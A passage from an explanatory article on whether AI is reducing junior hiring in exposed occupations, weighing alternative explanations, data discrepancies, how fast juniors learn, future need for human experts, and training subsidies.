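| How sensitive the occupation is to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points (could be chance) |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which also kept growing after rates peaked. The measure of sensitivity to interest rates dates from before 2020 and mostly captures goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected office jobs. But Hosseini and Lichtinger used a different test and also found no sign that juniors at firms with AI were more sensitive to rates than juniors elsewhere.

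Over-hiring by technology companies isn't the main explanation either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the same result when they excluded computer occupations, and only a slightly smaller one when they excluded technology firms. Young people's employment in exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic, but by November 2022 it had returned to about its 2018–2019 level relative to other jobs, and then kept falling.

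Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. The pandemic disrupted schooling, so employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared and hired fewer people for jobs that need a degree. If so, AI may account for only half of the gap. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge that degrees teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect from the estimate.

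The national effect may be much smaller than the ADP payroll data suggest. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points in those data but only 2.2 points in a large government survey, small enough to be chance. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the same researchers trace the difference between the two sources mainly to education, health care and public administration. AI probably explains some of the fall, since the gap is limited to young people and largest where AI replaces tasks, but the researchers say they can't yet tell how much.

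### Whether juniors reach harder work sooner

A shortage of junior jobs would matter less if the people who got them learned faster. A trainee's second year of matching invoices probably teaches her less than the first. If an agent does the matching, she could spend that year investigating odd payments or meeting clients.

There is little sign yet of this happening on a large scale. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that at firms that adopted AI, tasks it can do became less common in junior job adverts, but senior tasks did not measurably replace them. Promotions of juniors rose slightly. Adverts may lag behind changes in the work people do, and the data end in early 2025, before most people used agents.

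Doing harder work with AI may also teach less than it seems to. The junior patent lawyers whose drafts improved most with AI showed no gain on average when they worked without it, though few of them took that test. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, a February 2026 opinion piece in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that the novices who gain most from AI may be the least prepared to lead their fields later. It adds that employers often promote people based on their early output, which is a poor guide to ability if AI produced much of it.

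Faster learning can make up for some lost hiring. Suppose people work for 40 years and spend the first 10 becoming experts, which leaves 30 years as an expert. If a profession hires 19% fewer juniors but trains them in 6 years, each has 34 years as an expert, and the eventual number of experts is:

0.81 × 34 / 30 ≈ 92% of what it was

To make up the whole difference, juniors would have to become experts in about three years.

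### Whether anyone will need the experts

The stronger reply is that a profession can safely run out of experts if agents can work without them. Forecasters who expect AI to surpass human researchers in 2027 have good reason to doubt that today's trainees will ever be needed to check its work. If agents can do all of an accountant's job by 2032, a trainee who starts now and takes ten years to qualify will finish too late to be needed.

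Whether firms can stop training people without causing a shortage of experts depends on how soon agents are forecast to stop needing experts, compared with how long training takes. Suppose all firms stop hiring trainees today, in a profession where training takes 10 years and experts then work for 30. People already in training keep qualifying for 10 years, so there is no shortage until then. If agents no longer need experts by that time, the halt in hiring will not have caused a shortage.

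If agents still need experts and firms start hiring again only when the shortage begins, the new trainees will not be ready for another 10 years, and a third of the experts will have retired by then. In a profession with 5 years of training, the shortage would begin sooner, but only a sixth of the experts would be missing before new ones arrived. Firms have reduced hiring instead of stopping it, so any real shortage should be smaller.

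Ide doubts that people's know-how will become entirely irrelevant, because somebody has to judge whether AI's work is good enough, though agents are learning to do more of that too. But training can be worthwhile even if agents will probably replace experts. In the earlier example, training cost £12,000 and produced £60,000 if the trainee became useful, so it is worth paying for if there is more than a 20% chance that she will be needed. Somebody who is 75% sure that agents will make her skills worthless should still want her trained, though the firm would lose money by training her.

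### Paying for training

Ide suggests subsidies for mentoring and training, and taxes to discourage firms from automating too much entry-level work. In the example, a subsidy of just over £4,000 would persuade the firm to hire the trainee. Other firms would claim the same money for people they would have hired anyway, so the cost per extra trainee would be higher. A tax on automation could also discourage uses of agents that don't harm training.

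*The AI Expertise Paradox* recommends that employers and universities assess people through in-person exams, oral defences of their work and reviews of how they reached decisions. *Issues in Science and Technology* reports no trials of these ideas. Such assessments would motivate juniors to learn without giving firms a reason to hire them.

The closest thing to a tested remedy is to have junior engineers work in the same place as experienced ones, which is much simpler and doesn't involve AI. Emanuel and colleagues found that the young engineers they studied got more feedback when they worked this way, and later wrote better code. An employer could seat its remaining juniors beside its best people at little cost, provided those people have time to answer questions.
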